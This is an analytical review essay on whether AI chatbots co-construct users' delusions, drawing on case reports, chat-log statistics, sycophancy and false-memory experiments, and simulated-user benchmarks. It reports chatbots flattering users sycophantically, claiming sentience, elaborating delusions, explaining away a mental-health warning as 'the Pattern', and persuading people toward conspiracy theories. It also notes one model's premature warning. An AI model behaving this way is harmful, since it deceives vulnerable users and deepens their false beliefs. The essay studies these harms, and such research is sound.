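Stimulants and lack of sleep can both bring on psychosis, and both were present in both episodes. Ms. A also described a longstanding tendency to magical thinking. The main difference was that she relapsed without much encouragement from the chatbot. Pierre and colleagues accept that this supports the view that the chatbot's role was more coincidental than causal. But the second episode is not a clean test, because she had already worked out the belief about her brother in detail by then, and a belief may need less help to return than to form.

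Augustin and colleagues list four roles a chatbot can play: the catalyst of a new delusion, the amplifier of an existing one, the coauthor of a harmful story, or the object of a delusion. Only the coauthor role amounts to co-construction, and ChatGPT looks like a coauthor in Ms. A's first episode but mainly an object in her second.

### Eugene Torres and the limits of single cases

ScienceBlog reports that Osler uses a second case, that of Eugene Torres, to argue that the problem extends beyond clinical psychosis. Torres, a 42-year-old accountant in Manhattan, used ChatGPT for spreadsheets and legal advice. According to The New York Times' *They Asked an A.I. Chatbot Questions. The Answers Sent Them Spiraling* (2025), shortly after a painful break-up he began discussing the theory that reality is a computer simulation. When the chatbot asked whether reality had ever seemed to glitch, he replied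 that it hadn't really, but that he felt something was wrong with the world. It soon told him that he was one of the "Breakers", souls planted in a false reality.

For a week, Torres spent up to 16 hours a day talking to the chatbot, changed his medication and drug use on its advice, and cut off friends and family. About five days in, he wrote that a message telling him to get mental help had appeared and then vanished. That warning might have broken the delusion, but the chatbot made it part of the delusion by explaining it away as the work of "the Pattern".

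Torres is only loosely a non-clinical example. He and his mother said he had no history of mental illness that might explain the episode, but the newspaper reports no psychiatric assessment. He was also taking ketamine, an anaesthetic that can make people feel detached from reality. John Gruber (2025), who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, objected that the article had plenty of evidence that ChatGPT fed Torres's delusions but none that it caused them.

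Osler can accept much of this, since her second kind of case starts with the user. It is also hard to tell here whether the chatbot fed Torres's beliefs or caused them. Torres says he had a vague sense that something was wrong before the conversation. But the story of the Breakers came from the chatbot, so the chatbot did more than strengthen a belief he already held.

A transcript of a single case can show who contributed what, and in what order. One clear example is enough to establish that co-construction happens, if the term means that both sides supply content. But a transcript can't show how the conversation would have gone if the chatbot had answered differently. Published cases also don't show how often co-construction happens, because doctors and journalists publish cases they find unusual.

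A larger set of reports makes the evidence less dependent on a few dramatic stories. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 185 accounts sent to the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel that chatbots have harmed them. About half came from users and half from relatives, partners or others. Raters with clinical experience found descriptions of delusions in 102 accounts, and in 50 of those the chatbot had clearly validated the person's beliefs. The other 52 are hard to interpret, because someone describing a crisis in their own words may not mention what the chatbot wrote.

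Most people who gave a date said the harm began between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues note that in April OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o too sycophantic, and also introduced memory across chats. Both changes matter to Osler's argument because sycophancy increases affirmation and memory increases integration. But more people were also using chatbots, and the reports came from people who had already decided that a chatbot was involved. Morrin and colleagues therefore treat the reports as an early warning and draw no conclusions about what caused the harm or how common it is.

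### What the logs of 19 people contain

For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) obtained chat logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm, many of them through the same support group. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. After reading samples, the researchers defined 28 codes for what a message might contain, such as a user endorsing a delusion or a chatbot claiming to be sentient. They then had Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model, apply the codes to every message.

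To check the results, the researchers labelled 560 messages themselves. The model's labels matched the human majority's 77.9 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa, a measure on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.57. Agreement varied widely between codes and was barely above chance for the code marking whether a chatbot had misrepresented its abilities.

Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5 per cent of their messages. The chatbots claimed or implied sentience in 21.2 per cent of theirs, and attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5 per cent. Moore and colleagues give two figures for the share of chatbot messages that were sycophantic, more than 70 per cent in one passage and more than 80 per cent in another. Both need careful interpretation because the category includes summarising what the user has just said, which a good listener also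 does.

In a common pattern that comes closer to co-construction, the chatbot rephrased the user's idea, extended it and told the user how important it was. One user wondered whether an AI's inability to feel stillness might be evidence that it isn't sentient, and the chatbot called this a "huge potential angle" for AI research and philosophy.

The logs also support Osler's claim that users experience a chatbot as a quasi-Other. All 19 users wrote as though the chatbot were sentient, and in all but one of the logs the chatbot presented itself that way. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was about seven times as likely to express it within the next three messages, and about four times as likely to claim sentience. Conversations also went on for more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side. Someone already absorbed in a conversation may be more likely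 both to write such a message and to keep going, so this doesn't show that romance prolonged the conversations.

These users mostly wrote as if they believed someone was there. Osler's concept does not require that belief, so they are extreme cases of what she describes. One of them began by writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe it was a sentient version of a character.

Moore and colleagues left out logs that showed no sign of delusion and had no comparison group of ordinary users, so we can't tell from their percentages how conversations that went badly differ from those that went well. The 19 users may not even be typical of users in trouble. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) cites an estimate by OpenAI that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users in 2025, about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Few of them will have joined a support group or given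 their chats to researchers, and for many the chatbot may have had nothing to do with their condition.

### Four paths of influence

Counting messages cannot establish who was influencing whom. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this influence in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, using 390,447 messages, also from 19 people. The two teams overlap and their collections differ by only about 1,100 messages, so the second paper is a further analysis of essentially the same logs, not an independent confirmation.

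Mehta and colleagues classified each message by whether it endorsed a delusion, meaning that it showed apparent belief in something impossible or highly implausible. They excluded jokes, fiction and hypothetical talk. A language model labelled the messages, and the researchers compared its labels with the majority view of three human raters. When the model flagged a user's message, the raters agreed 67 per cent of the time, and it caught 80 per cent of the user messages that they flagged. For chatbot messages, the figures were 75 and 82 per cent. The raters agreed only moderately with one another. Overall, the model flagged 15.3 per cent of user messages and 28.6 per cent of chatbot messages.

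These labels describe the text of a conversation, which may not reflect what the user believes. A user might pretend to believe a delusion to see how the chatbot responds, or firmly hold one while asking for help with a spreadsheet, as Torres did. The study therefore measures how delusional statements spread through a conversation, which is only indirect evidence of how firmly anyone believed them.

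The statistical model treats each delusional message as a push that makes later delusional messages more likely. The push weakens with every turn, and pushes that come close together add up. There are four paths, because each side can influence the other and also itself. For a single message, the influence that remains after *n* turns is

influence = β × e^(−λn)

β is the starting strength, λ is the rate of decay, and *n* counts only the messages of the speaker receiving the influence. Influence is measured in log-odds, where adding 1 multiplies the odds of a delusional message by about 2.7. The last column of the table gives the average influence accumulated along each path from all earlier messages in a conversation.

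| Path | Starting strength (β) | Decay rate (λ) | Half-life in turns | Average built up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 1.51 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User to user | 1.01 | 0.29 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to chatbot | 1.25 | 0.27 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

In a typical conversation with nothing delusional in it so far, the statistical model estimates about a 7 per cent chance that the chatbot's next message will endorse a delusion. One delusional message from the user raises this to about 21 per cent. The effect in the other direction is much smaller, as one delusional message from the chatbot raises the chance that the user's next message will be delusional from about 5 to about 8 per cent.

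The user's influence then fades faster:

| Turns later | User's influence on the chatbot | Chatbot's influence on the user |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.09 |

The two influences are equal when *n* = ln(5.68 ÷ 1.25) ÷ (1.51 − 0.86) ≈ 2.3 turns, where 1.51 and 0.86 are the decay rates. The chatbot's influence is therefore larger from the third turn onwards.

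By then, however, little of either influence is left. Summed over all later turns, a single message from the user still has more influence than one from the chatbot, about 1.6 against 0.9. The chatbot's influence has the higher average in the logs because the chatbots wrote so many more delusional messages. Even that difference is uncertain, since the confidence intervals for the two averages overlap. The evidence that the chatbot's influence lasts longer is therefore better than the evidence that it is stronger overall.

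### The chatbot's influence on itself

The strongest influence by far was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. On average, its previous statements nearly tripled the odds that its next message would endorse a delusion. In about a quarter of chatbot messages, they raised the odds more than sevenfold. The user's own earlier statements had an effect that large in fewer than 3 per cent of user messages. Once the chatbot's influence on itself had risen, it tended to stay high. Mehta and colleagues could still detect this persistence 17 chatbot messages later, compared with 10 messages for the user's influence on themselves and 4 for the user's influence on the chatbot.

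This fits how chatbots work. A language model writes each reply by continuing the text of the conversation, including its own earlier replies. Once it has produced the claim that a user has awakened a conscious machine, that claim is part of the text it continues. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel, which keeps turning after someone sets it in motion.

The finding complicates Osler's account, which mostly blames sycophancy. Mehta and colleagues associate sycophancy with the two paths between user and chatbot, and both were weaker on average than the chatbot's consistency with itself. If they are right, making a chatbot less sycophantic would not solve the whole problem, because it could keep defending a claim after the user had stopped making it. But sycophancy and self-consistency are not fully separate, since a chatbot may have made the original claim to please the user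 and may repeat it partly because the user welcomed it.

In Osler's description of distributed delusion, the user holds the false belief and the chatbot affirms it. In these logs, however, much of what keeps the delusion going is on the chatbot's side, in the written conversation.

### Comparing two-way and one-way influence

Mehta and colleagues tested whether the chatbots were only echoing people who would have become deluded anyway. They removed the path from chatbot to user, fitted the model again, and compared the two fits with a likelihood-ratio test, which measures how much worse a model fits the data when part of it is missing.

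The one-way model fitted much worse. The test statistic was 2988.49 with 3 degrees of freedom, one for each quantity removed: the average strength of the path, how much that strength varies between people, and its decay rate. With 3 degrees of freedom, a statistic of about 16 would correspond to a probability below 0.001. The statistic is this large partly because there were roughly 180,000 user messages, and with that much data even a modest effect produces a huge statistic.

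The test shows that the chatbot's earlier messages help to predict the user's next one, even after accounting for what the user had already written. Economists call this Granger causality, but it doesn't establish that the chatbot's messages caused the user's. Something outside the chat log, such as a sleepless night, could influence the user's messages while the chatbot's replies merely reflect it.

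Labelling errors could also exaggerate the chatbot's influence. Suppose a user writes something delusional and the labelling model misses it, but catches the chatbot's reply, which repeats the idea. If the user continues in the same vein, the statistical model will attribute this to the chatbot, because the user's first message wasn't labelled delusional. The labelling model was also given the three messages before each one it labelled, so a delusional reply from the chatbot might have made the user's next message look more delusional than it was. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis treats the labels as free of error, but they do not estimate how much of the effect such errors explain.

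An experiment that varied the chatbot's replies at random would remove most of these doubts, but trying to produce delusions like these in volunteers would be unethical. The model also resets to zero at the start of each conversation, so it cannot detect influence that builds up over months or passes from one chat to the next through the user's memory or the chatbot's. Osler expects integration to be closest in these cases.

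### Newer models and longer conversations

Where the researchers could identify the chatbot, it was mostly GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) examined whether later models behave the same way. They took 589 conversation excerpts from 18 of the participants and had each model write its own reply at every point where the original chatbot had replied. Each reply continued the original transcript, so a model's earlier replies could not affect the rest of the conversation.

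In the original transcripts, 86.2 per cent of the replies tested for delusional content contained it, but this baseline is misleading because the researchers had chosen those passages for their bad behaviour. GPT-4o produced such content 50.3 per cent of the time when they ran it again, which is a fairer baseline. GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model, did so 15.6 per cent of the time. Rates across all the models tested ranged from about 11 per cent for a small version of GPT-5.4 to about 70 per cent for a version of xAI's Grok 4.20. Findings from the GPT-4o logs may therefore overstate the risk with some newer chatbots but describe others quite well.

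The researchers also varied how much of the earlier conversation a model received. With GPT-5.4, an extra 100 messages raised delusional content by about 4 percentage points, even after they allowed for how often the original chatbot had already written such content. Because the user's latest message stayed the same, this is experimental evidence that a conversation's history affects a chatbot's replies. It fits Mehta and colleagues' finding that delusional content persists in the chatbot's messages, although the added history also included the user's messages. The test had no live user, so *DelusionEval* cannot show whether or how a chatbot influences the user.

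### Delusion-related language over 34 turns

In March 2026, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues also tracked the user's language, but with simulated users. Their paper, *AI Psychosis*, cites Osler and distributed cognition for the idea that AI systems can be partners in building beliefs. They started with 1,166 people who had each posted at least 100 times in Reddit communities about experiences such as paranoia, hearing voices and feeling unreal. They matched these with 18,596 people from communities about subjects such as cooking and engineering, so that the two groups posted similar amounts and wrote in similar ways.

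A language model then imitated each person, using five of their posts as examples, and held 34-turn conversations with GPT-5 and two smaller models. The researchers trained a classifier to score each message from 0 to 1 for delusion-related language. With all three chatbots, scores averaged between 0.72 and 0.75 in the first group and about 0.37 in the comparison group. Scores rose during the conversations in the first group, with slopes between 0.018 and 0.021, and fell slightly in the comparison group. They rose fastest in talk that questioned whether reality is real, which is also how Torres's conversation began.

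In a further test, the researchers told the chatbot the simulated user's current score before each reply. The scores then fell instead of rising, with a slope of −0.019 for GPT-5. Changing what the chatbot was told altered the course of the conversation, and the real logs lack this kind of control. But the simulated user was another language model, which continues text in a given style and so may follow a chatbot's lead more readily than a person would.

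The score is also a loose measure of delusion. The classifier learned to distinguish posts in two sets of communities, so the score may partly reflect topic. Several of the communities are about depersonalisation and derealisation, conditions in which people feel that they or their surroundings are unreal but usually know that this is only a feeling. Someone who describes that experience accurately could get a high score without holding a false belief. Shimgekar and colleagues accept that a change in the score is a change in language, which may not reflect a change in belief.

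### Mutual influence and the framework

Mehta and colleagues predicted users' messages better when they took the chatbot's messages into account. If the one-way model had fitted just as well, the comparison would have counted against Osler, because these logs would have given little reason to think that users and chatbots build delusions together. The result also gives some support to the modest reading of distributed cognition, on which "distributed" describes what researchers should study as a unit.

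The statistical model doesn't support the stronger claim that the chatbot is part of the user's thinking. It represents the user and the chatbot as separate speakers who affect each other, which is only coupling, and Rupert's embedded view would predict the same four paths. No value of β or λ would mark the point at which the chatbot went from influencing the user's thinking to being part of it.

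If distribution comes in degrees, as Osler holds, the chatbot's influence should be greater on people who trust it more, use it more regularly and have tailored it more closely to themselves. Mehta and colleagues found that this influence varied in strength between participants, but they had no measure of integration to compare it with. Even a clear link between integration and influence would not decide between Osler and Rupert, since people generally give more weight to sources they trust.

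The logs also provide much more evidence about the chatbot's function as a quasi-Other than about its function as a cognitive artefact. Moore and colleagues' codes cover affection, flattery and claims of sentience, which all bear on the first function, but none of the 28 codes records whether someone was using the chatbot to remember, plan or work something out. Osler's case for calling these delusions distributed depends on the chatbot's function as a cognitive artefact, which nobody has yet measured in the logs.

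## What experiments and simulations show

Unlike chat logs, experiments let researchers decide at random who gets which replies. For ethical reasons, experiments with people deal with small errors, such as a detail of a robbery, a view of an old quarrel or a half-believed conspiracy theory. To study more dangerous conversations, researchers replace the person with a script or a second language model.

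### Memories of a robbery

For *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 200 people a silent security-camera film of an armed robbery at a shop and randomly divided them into four groups. One group went straight to a memory test. The other three first answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which contained something false. One of the five asked about a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", although they had arrived on foot.

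One of these groups answered on an online form and another answered a chatbot with a fixed script. The last group talked to a chatbot built on a language model, which the researchers had told to agree with and reinforce each answer. When someone said yes to the question about the camera, this chatbot praised their attention to detail and added that the camera had probably recorded the robbers' vehicle. The table shows the average number of false memories per person, out of a possible five.

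| Group | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No misleading questions | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Online form | 1.08 | 1.46 |
| Scripted chatbot | 1.34 | 1.42 |
| Chatbot that affirmed answers | 1.82 | 1.84 |

The comparison between the two chatbots matters most for Osler's argument because both asked the same misleading questions but only one commented on the answers. The comments added about half a false memory per person, a narrowly statistically significant difference (p = 0.04).

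The false memories remained a week later, but by then the control group, which had seen no misleading questions, also made more mistakes. The affirming chatbot's group therefore went from having more than three times as many false memories as the control group to 1.8 times as many. The chatbot's group also remained more confident in its false memories.

The experiment combines Osler's two sources of error. The chatbot introduces the car, the participant accepts it, and the chatbot affirms and elaborates on what the participant has said. But the participants talked to it for only 10 to 20 minutes and did not rely on it to remember anything. A chatbot can evidently distort someone's memory without being closely integrated into their thinking.

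A later experiment compared a chatbot with a text that doesn't reply, which is close to the contrast between LLM-Otto's chatbot and a notebook. In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) had 180 people read an article. Some then read an honest or misleading summary of it, some discussed it with an honest or misleading chatbot, and some did neither. The misleading summary produced false memories, and the misleading chatbot produced significantly more. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* points out that the researchers tested only immediate recall of material with no personal importance. Four people worked on both this study and the robbery study, and no independent group appears to have repeated either.

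LLM-Otto's false memory concerns his own life. Psychologists have created false memories of that kind without chatbots, most famously by persuading adults that they got lost in a shopping mall as children. Chan and colleagues cite a combined analysis of eight such studies, with 423 participants, in which 30.4 per cent formed a false memory. The rate was 46.1 per cent when researchers included details about the participant in the suggestion, asked the participant to imagine the event and did not show a photo of it.

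A chatbot with a memory could easily supply personal details and invite someone to imagine a scene. The absence of a photo fits less well with Osler's suggestion about a generated picture of the museum. Because the higher rate of false memories was found with all three features together, it doesn't prove that photos make false memories less likely, but it also doesn't support the idea that Otto would need a picture.

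Chatbots can also help people remember. In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, Dando and Adam (2025) found that mock witnesses recalled more effectively in a longer, in-person interview if a chatbot had first asked them brief questions. Both results fit the framework, since a tool that takes part in remembering could make it better or worse.

### Who was right in a quarrel

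In Osler's break-up example, a man grows more certain that his former partner was to blame because a chatbot keeps agreeing with him. Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested something similar in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026). They first gave 11 language models personal dilemmas and found that the models endorsed the user's actions 49 per cent more often than people did. The dilemmas included posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of those cases.

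Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real quarrel and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. Those it endorsed later rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The other two experiments used invented quarrels and a single reply, and the effects were larger. In letters to the other person, 50 per cent of participants apologised or admitted fault after an endorsing reply, compared with 75 per cent after a critical one.

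None of these experiments had a neutral chatbot, so we can't tell whether endorsement made people more certain or criticism made them less certain. Cheng and colleagues left one out because people often took neutral replies as agreement. That observation supports Osler, whose example of the Swiss inheritance works only if users take a chatbot's cooperation as agreement, as many apparently do.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) did use a neutral chatbot, and had a second language model remove any remaining approval from its replies. In one of their experiments, 1,099 people each had a single conversation about a conflict. Those who talked to a sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who talked to the neutral one. Feeling more in the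 right is not quite the same as blaming someone else, so both sets of results can be correct. But part of the effect that Cheng and colleagues found may come from the critical chatbot.

Two of their comparisons are relevant to the quasi-Other. In one experiment, half the participants read a warm, human-sounding reply and half read a neutral, machine-like one. In another, the researchers told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI system. Neither difference significantly changed how strongly an endorsing reply made people feel they were in the right. However, the effect of endorsement was stronger among people who thought the adviser was objective.

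Osler's argument includes both the chatbot's air of authority and its human qualities, and the authority mattered more in this experiment. But reading one reply to an invented quarrel is very different from months of conversation with a companion like Sarai, so human warmth may still matter in a long relationship.

### Opinions and everyday decisions

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, had 3,285 Americans chat briefly with chatbots about political issues such as gun control and abortion. Sycophantic chatbots made participants' views more extreme and made participants more certain of their views, while disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect.

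The last of the three experiments described in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) separated the effects of facts from those of approval. Some chatbots offered facts that supported or opposed the participant's view, while others only validated or disagreed. The one-sided facts mainly accounted for the change in attitudes, and the approval mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. So a chatbot may strengthen a belief more by supplying reasons than by praising the user. ChatGPT also supplied reasons when it listed for Ms. A the traces her brother had left online.

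The best contrary evidence comes from an experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They gave 1,500 people a selection from 30 tasks, such as sharing money with a stranger or forecasting the stock market. Participants said which way they were leaning, then talked to an ordinary chatbot, a more sycophantic one or none, and finally made their choice.

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63 per cent more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. But people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together than without a chatbot, by 0.22 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how much people typically differ, and an effect of 0.2 is usually considered small. Making the chatbot more sycophantic reduced this effect but did not push people further apart than having no chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann had surveyed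 249 researchers beforehand, and 82.3 per cent predicted that the ordinary chatbot would push people apart.

Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot gave enough useful information to outweigh its flattery. In tasks with a correct answer, the chatbot made people slightly more accurate. It also made them more confident, including in tasks that had no correct answer.

These findings conflict less than they appear to, because Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot with no chatbot, whereas Cheng and colleagues compared two chatbots with opposite instructions. Conlon and Schwardmann report that Rathje and colleagues also found no effect on attitudes from chatbots without special instructions.

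The subject matter differs too. A chatbot has a good deal of information about stock markets that its user lacks, but its only information about a private quarrel is what the user has told it. Osler's argument implies that sycophancy should do more damage when the subject is a private quarrel, and the results fit that. A proper test would require giving the same people both kinds of problem and measuring the effects in the same way.

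### Talking people into and out of conspiracy theories

In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, which became the main evidence that chatbots can correct false beliefs. According to *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025), participants named a conspiracy theory they believed and then had a three-round conversation with GPT-4 Turbo. The chatbot argued against that theory with some participants and discussed an unrelated topic with the others.

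Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) have since tested whether a chatbot can also do the reverse. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, they asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. A chatbot then argued for or against it. The table shows the average change in belief, in points.

| Chatbot | Told to argue for the theory | Told to argue against it |
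|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only true claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction to promote a theory and argued against it instead, which lowered belief by 14 points. The other models were about as good at spreading false beliefs as at correcting them. Participants thought GPT-4o was more collaborative and gave them more new information when it promoted a theory. Even when GPT-4o had to stick to true claims, it raised belief a little by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context, so a chatbot can mislead someone without inventing anything.

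Correction reversed the new beliefs. In a second conversation right after the experiment, participants were told which claims had been false. In the first study, belief then fell to about six points below its starting level. One participant's belief that the government was spreading chemicals from aircraft rose from 49 to 99 after the first conversation and fell to 10 after the second.

Clinical delusions resist correction, so these beliefs were not delusions. The participants had chosen theories they were unsure about, and the correction came within minutes. Someone who had defended a theory to their family for months might react differently.

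The theories also concerned public matters, on which a chatbot can cite evidence. If a belief concerned private matters, the chatbot could still express doubt or ask for evidence, but these experiments don't test how well that works.

### Three weeks of advice

Self-narratives are harder to study than memories or opinions because people usually form them over a long time. In the longest experiment in this group, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks. The researchers deliberately chose topics likely to draw bad advice, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

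By the end, the sycophantic chatbot had not significantly changed how people rated themselves against the average person, compared with the neutral one (a difference of 0.06 standard deviations). People showed a slightly larger tendency to rate themselves above others in their own lives, but this could have been chance. Rathje and colleagues found that sycophantic chatbots raised people's opinion of themselves after a brief conversation. Their participants had talked about politics, and their study used different comparisons, so it is unclear whether the effect faded or depended on the method.

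The sycophantic chatbot changed how people felt about others. Its users were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than users of the neutral chatbot (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent as much time with other people. Users of the neutral chatbot felt that the people around them understood them better than the chatbot did, by 0.56 points. Among users of the sycophantic chatbot, this gap was only 0.13 points.

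This small drop in satisfaction resembles a very mild form of existential drift. But it is much less serious than losing the sense of a shared world, and three weeks is too short to tell whether it would grow.

Neither research team asked participants to tell the story of part of their lives before using the chatbot and again afterwards. Someone could come to see a break-up, or their whole childhood, quite differently without changing their opinion of their own intelligence or kindness. These results therefore provide little evidence about self-narratives in Osler's sense.

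### Does closer integration matter?

The chat logs could not show whether closer integration gives a chatbot more influence, and the experiments offer only indirect evidence. Ibrahim and colleagues cite evidence that personalisation makes chatbots more sycophantic. They reset their own chatbots after every conversation, yet participants felt better understood as the weeks went on. That feeling can evidently grow even when the chatbot has no memory of earlier conversations, although memory might strengthen it.

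None of the experiments with people described so far varied the chatbot's memory or personalisation. Several compared participants who already differed in their attitudes to AI or their use of it.

| Study | Participants who... | Were... |
|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues | trusted AI more | easier to persuade in either direction |
| Cheng and colleagues | had a more positive attitude to AI | more affected by endorsement, in one experiment |
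| Ibrahim and colleagues | trusted AI advice more | no more affected on the main measures |
| Costello and colleagues | used AI often | harder to persuade |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | used AI at least weekly | moved further away from their initial leaning |
| Chan and colleagues | were more used to chatbots | less likely to form false memories |

People who trust a chatbot more are usually more influenced by it, as Osler would expect. Regular users are more resistant to persuasion and false memories, perhaps because they have seen chatbots make mistakes. Heersmink's scale counts both trust and long use towards integration, so a single overall rating could hide their opposite effects.

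This is only weak evidence, because the questions were about AI or chatbots in general. A person may use ChatGPT every day for work without relying on it to remember anything about their life. People also choose how much to use AI, and those who use it most may differ in other ways. A further complication is that Chan and colleagues found that people more familiar with AI technology, as opposed to chatbots, formed more false memories.

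### Simulated users and escalating delusions

Researchers can test how a chatbot responds to a serious delusion by writing the user's side of the conversation themselves. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), an early example by Yeung and colleagues, introduced a test called Psychosis-Bench. It scores a chatbot's replies on whether they confirm a delusion, help the user do something harmful, or direct the user to outside support.

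In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) used the same three scores in longer conversations. They drew on 40 real cases to create 30 imaginary users, each with a delusion, such as believing that a chatbot was sentient or that they had a spiritual mission. A language model played these users in 16-turn conversations in which their distress increased until they talked of harming themselves or others. In a matched set of conversations, the same users were just as distressed but not deluded.

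GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed a delusion in fewer than 5 per cent of their replies to the deluded users. Llama-3.3-70B did so in 41 per cent, and three smaller models that anyone can download did so in 53 to 61 per cent. Some models were also up to 4.5 times less likely to direct deluded users to help than other users, although they detected distress about equally well in both groups.

Aquilina and colleagues found that this failure was associated with the models gradually accepting the user's premises, as Osler's account would suggest, and not with sympathy for the user's feelings.

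Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, held a 30-day conversation with each of 15 models, sending them all the same message each day in the voice of an isolated remote worker who was sleeping badly. The messages began with a reasonable question about online privacy. By the tenth day the worker was asking whether someone was targeting him personally, and soon afterwards whether his friends, colleagues and family were under outside influence. Four trained psychology students judged when each model began to treat this as a possible mental health problem. The researchers also counted the days on which each model advised him to use chatbots less or stop using them.

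| Model | First treated it as a mental health problem | Days it advised using chatbots less |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Day 3 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Day 5 | 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Day 6 | 24 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | Day 7 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | Day 14 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Day 21 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | Day 22 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | Day 22 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Day 24 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Day 26 | 2 |
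| Claude Opus 3 | Day 26 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Never | 0 |

Sterna and colleagues consider Claude Haiku 4.5's warning on day 3 premature, since the worker had said only that he couldn't sleep because he kept thinking about being watched. The two GPT-5.1 models identified the problem but kept presenting themselves as the ones to talk to, even though AI was becoming part of what he feared.

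Sterna and colleagues describe the four models in the last row as co-constructing the delusion, which is too strong because the worker's next message was the same whether the chatbot had agreed with him, challenged him or told him to see a doctor. The models offered material for a delusion, but there was no real person to adopt it. Each model also went through the script only once, so a second run could have ranked some of them differently.

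The simulated users in Aquilina and colleagues' study could respond, but they were language models playing a role described in their instructions, and may have persisted in a delusion because they were instructed to. All these simulations test the chatbot's half of the exchange. They can show which models encourage a deluded user and how this changes as a conversation gets longer, but not whether a person would believe the replies, remember them the next day or act on them.

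United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a study that also models the user's side of the conversation, with an imaginary user who always revises beliefs in a perfectly rational way. Even this user can end up convinced of something false. For example, the user might suspect a hidden pattern in stock market data. The chatbot agrees, the user becomes more confident and proposes a bolder version, and the chatbot agrees again.

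The model gives some support to Osler's claim that the problem lies in the exchange and not simply in a gullible user. But this depends on the user treating at least some of the agreement as evidence. A rational person who knew that a chatbot agreed with everything would learn nothing from its agreement. Experiments can test how people actually interpret it.

### An experiment that would test the framework

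To test whether integration matters, researchers would have to vary it themselves and then take the chatbot away. They could ask volunteers to use a chatbot for six weeks to keep track of their outings, meals and conversations. Each evening, before opening the chatbot, the volunteers would record the day's events on a form they couldn't look at again. The researchers could then compare the volunteers' later memories with these records.

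Half the volunteers, chosen at random, would use a closely integrated chatbot that remembers earlier conversations, adapts to each volunteer and helps them recall past events. The other half would use a version that remembers nothing for the same amount of time, and would recall events on their own before discussing them. In the fifth week, both versions would introduce the same number of small errors, such as naming the wrong café for a lunch with a friend. A third group would read similar errors in a written summary, to show how much the conversation contributed.

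If integration matters as Osler suggests, the first group should adopt more of the errors than the second. If both groups adopted the same number, one of the clearest predictions of her account would be wrong, although chatbots could still be persuasive. The result might also depend on which feature the researchers changed, so further groups could use a chatbot that has a memory but doesn't help recall events, or one that helps recall events but has no memory.

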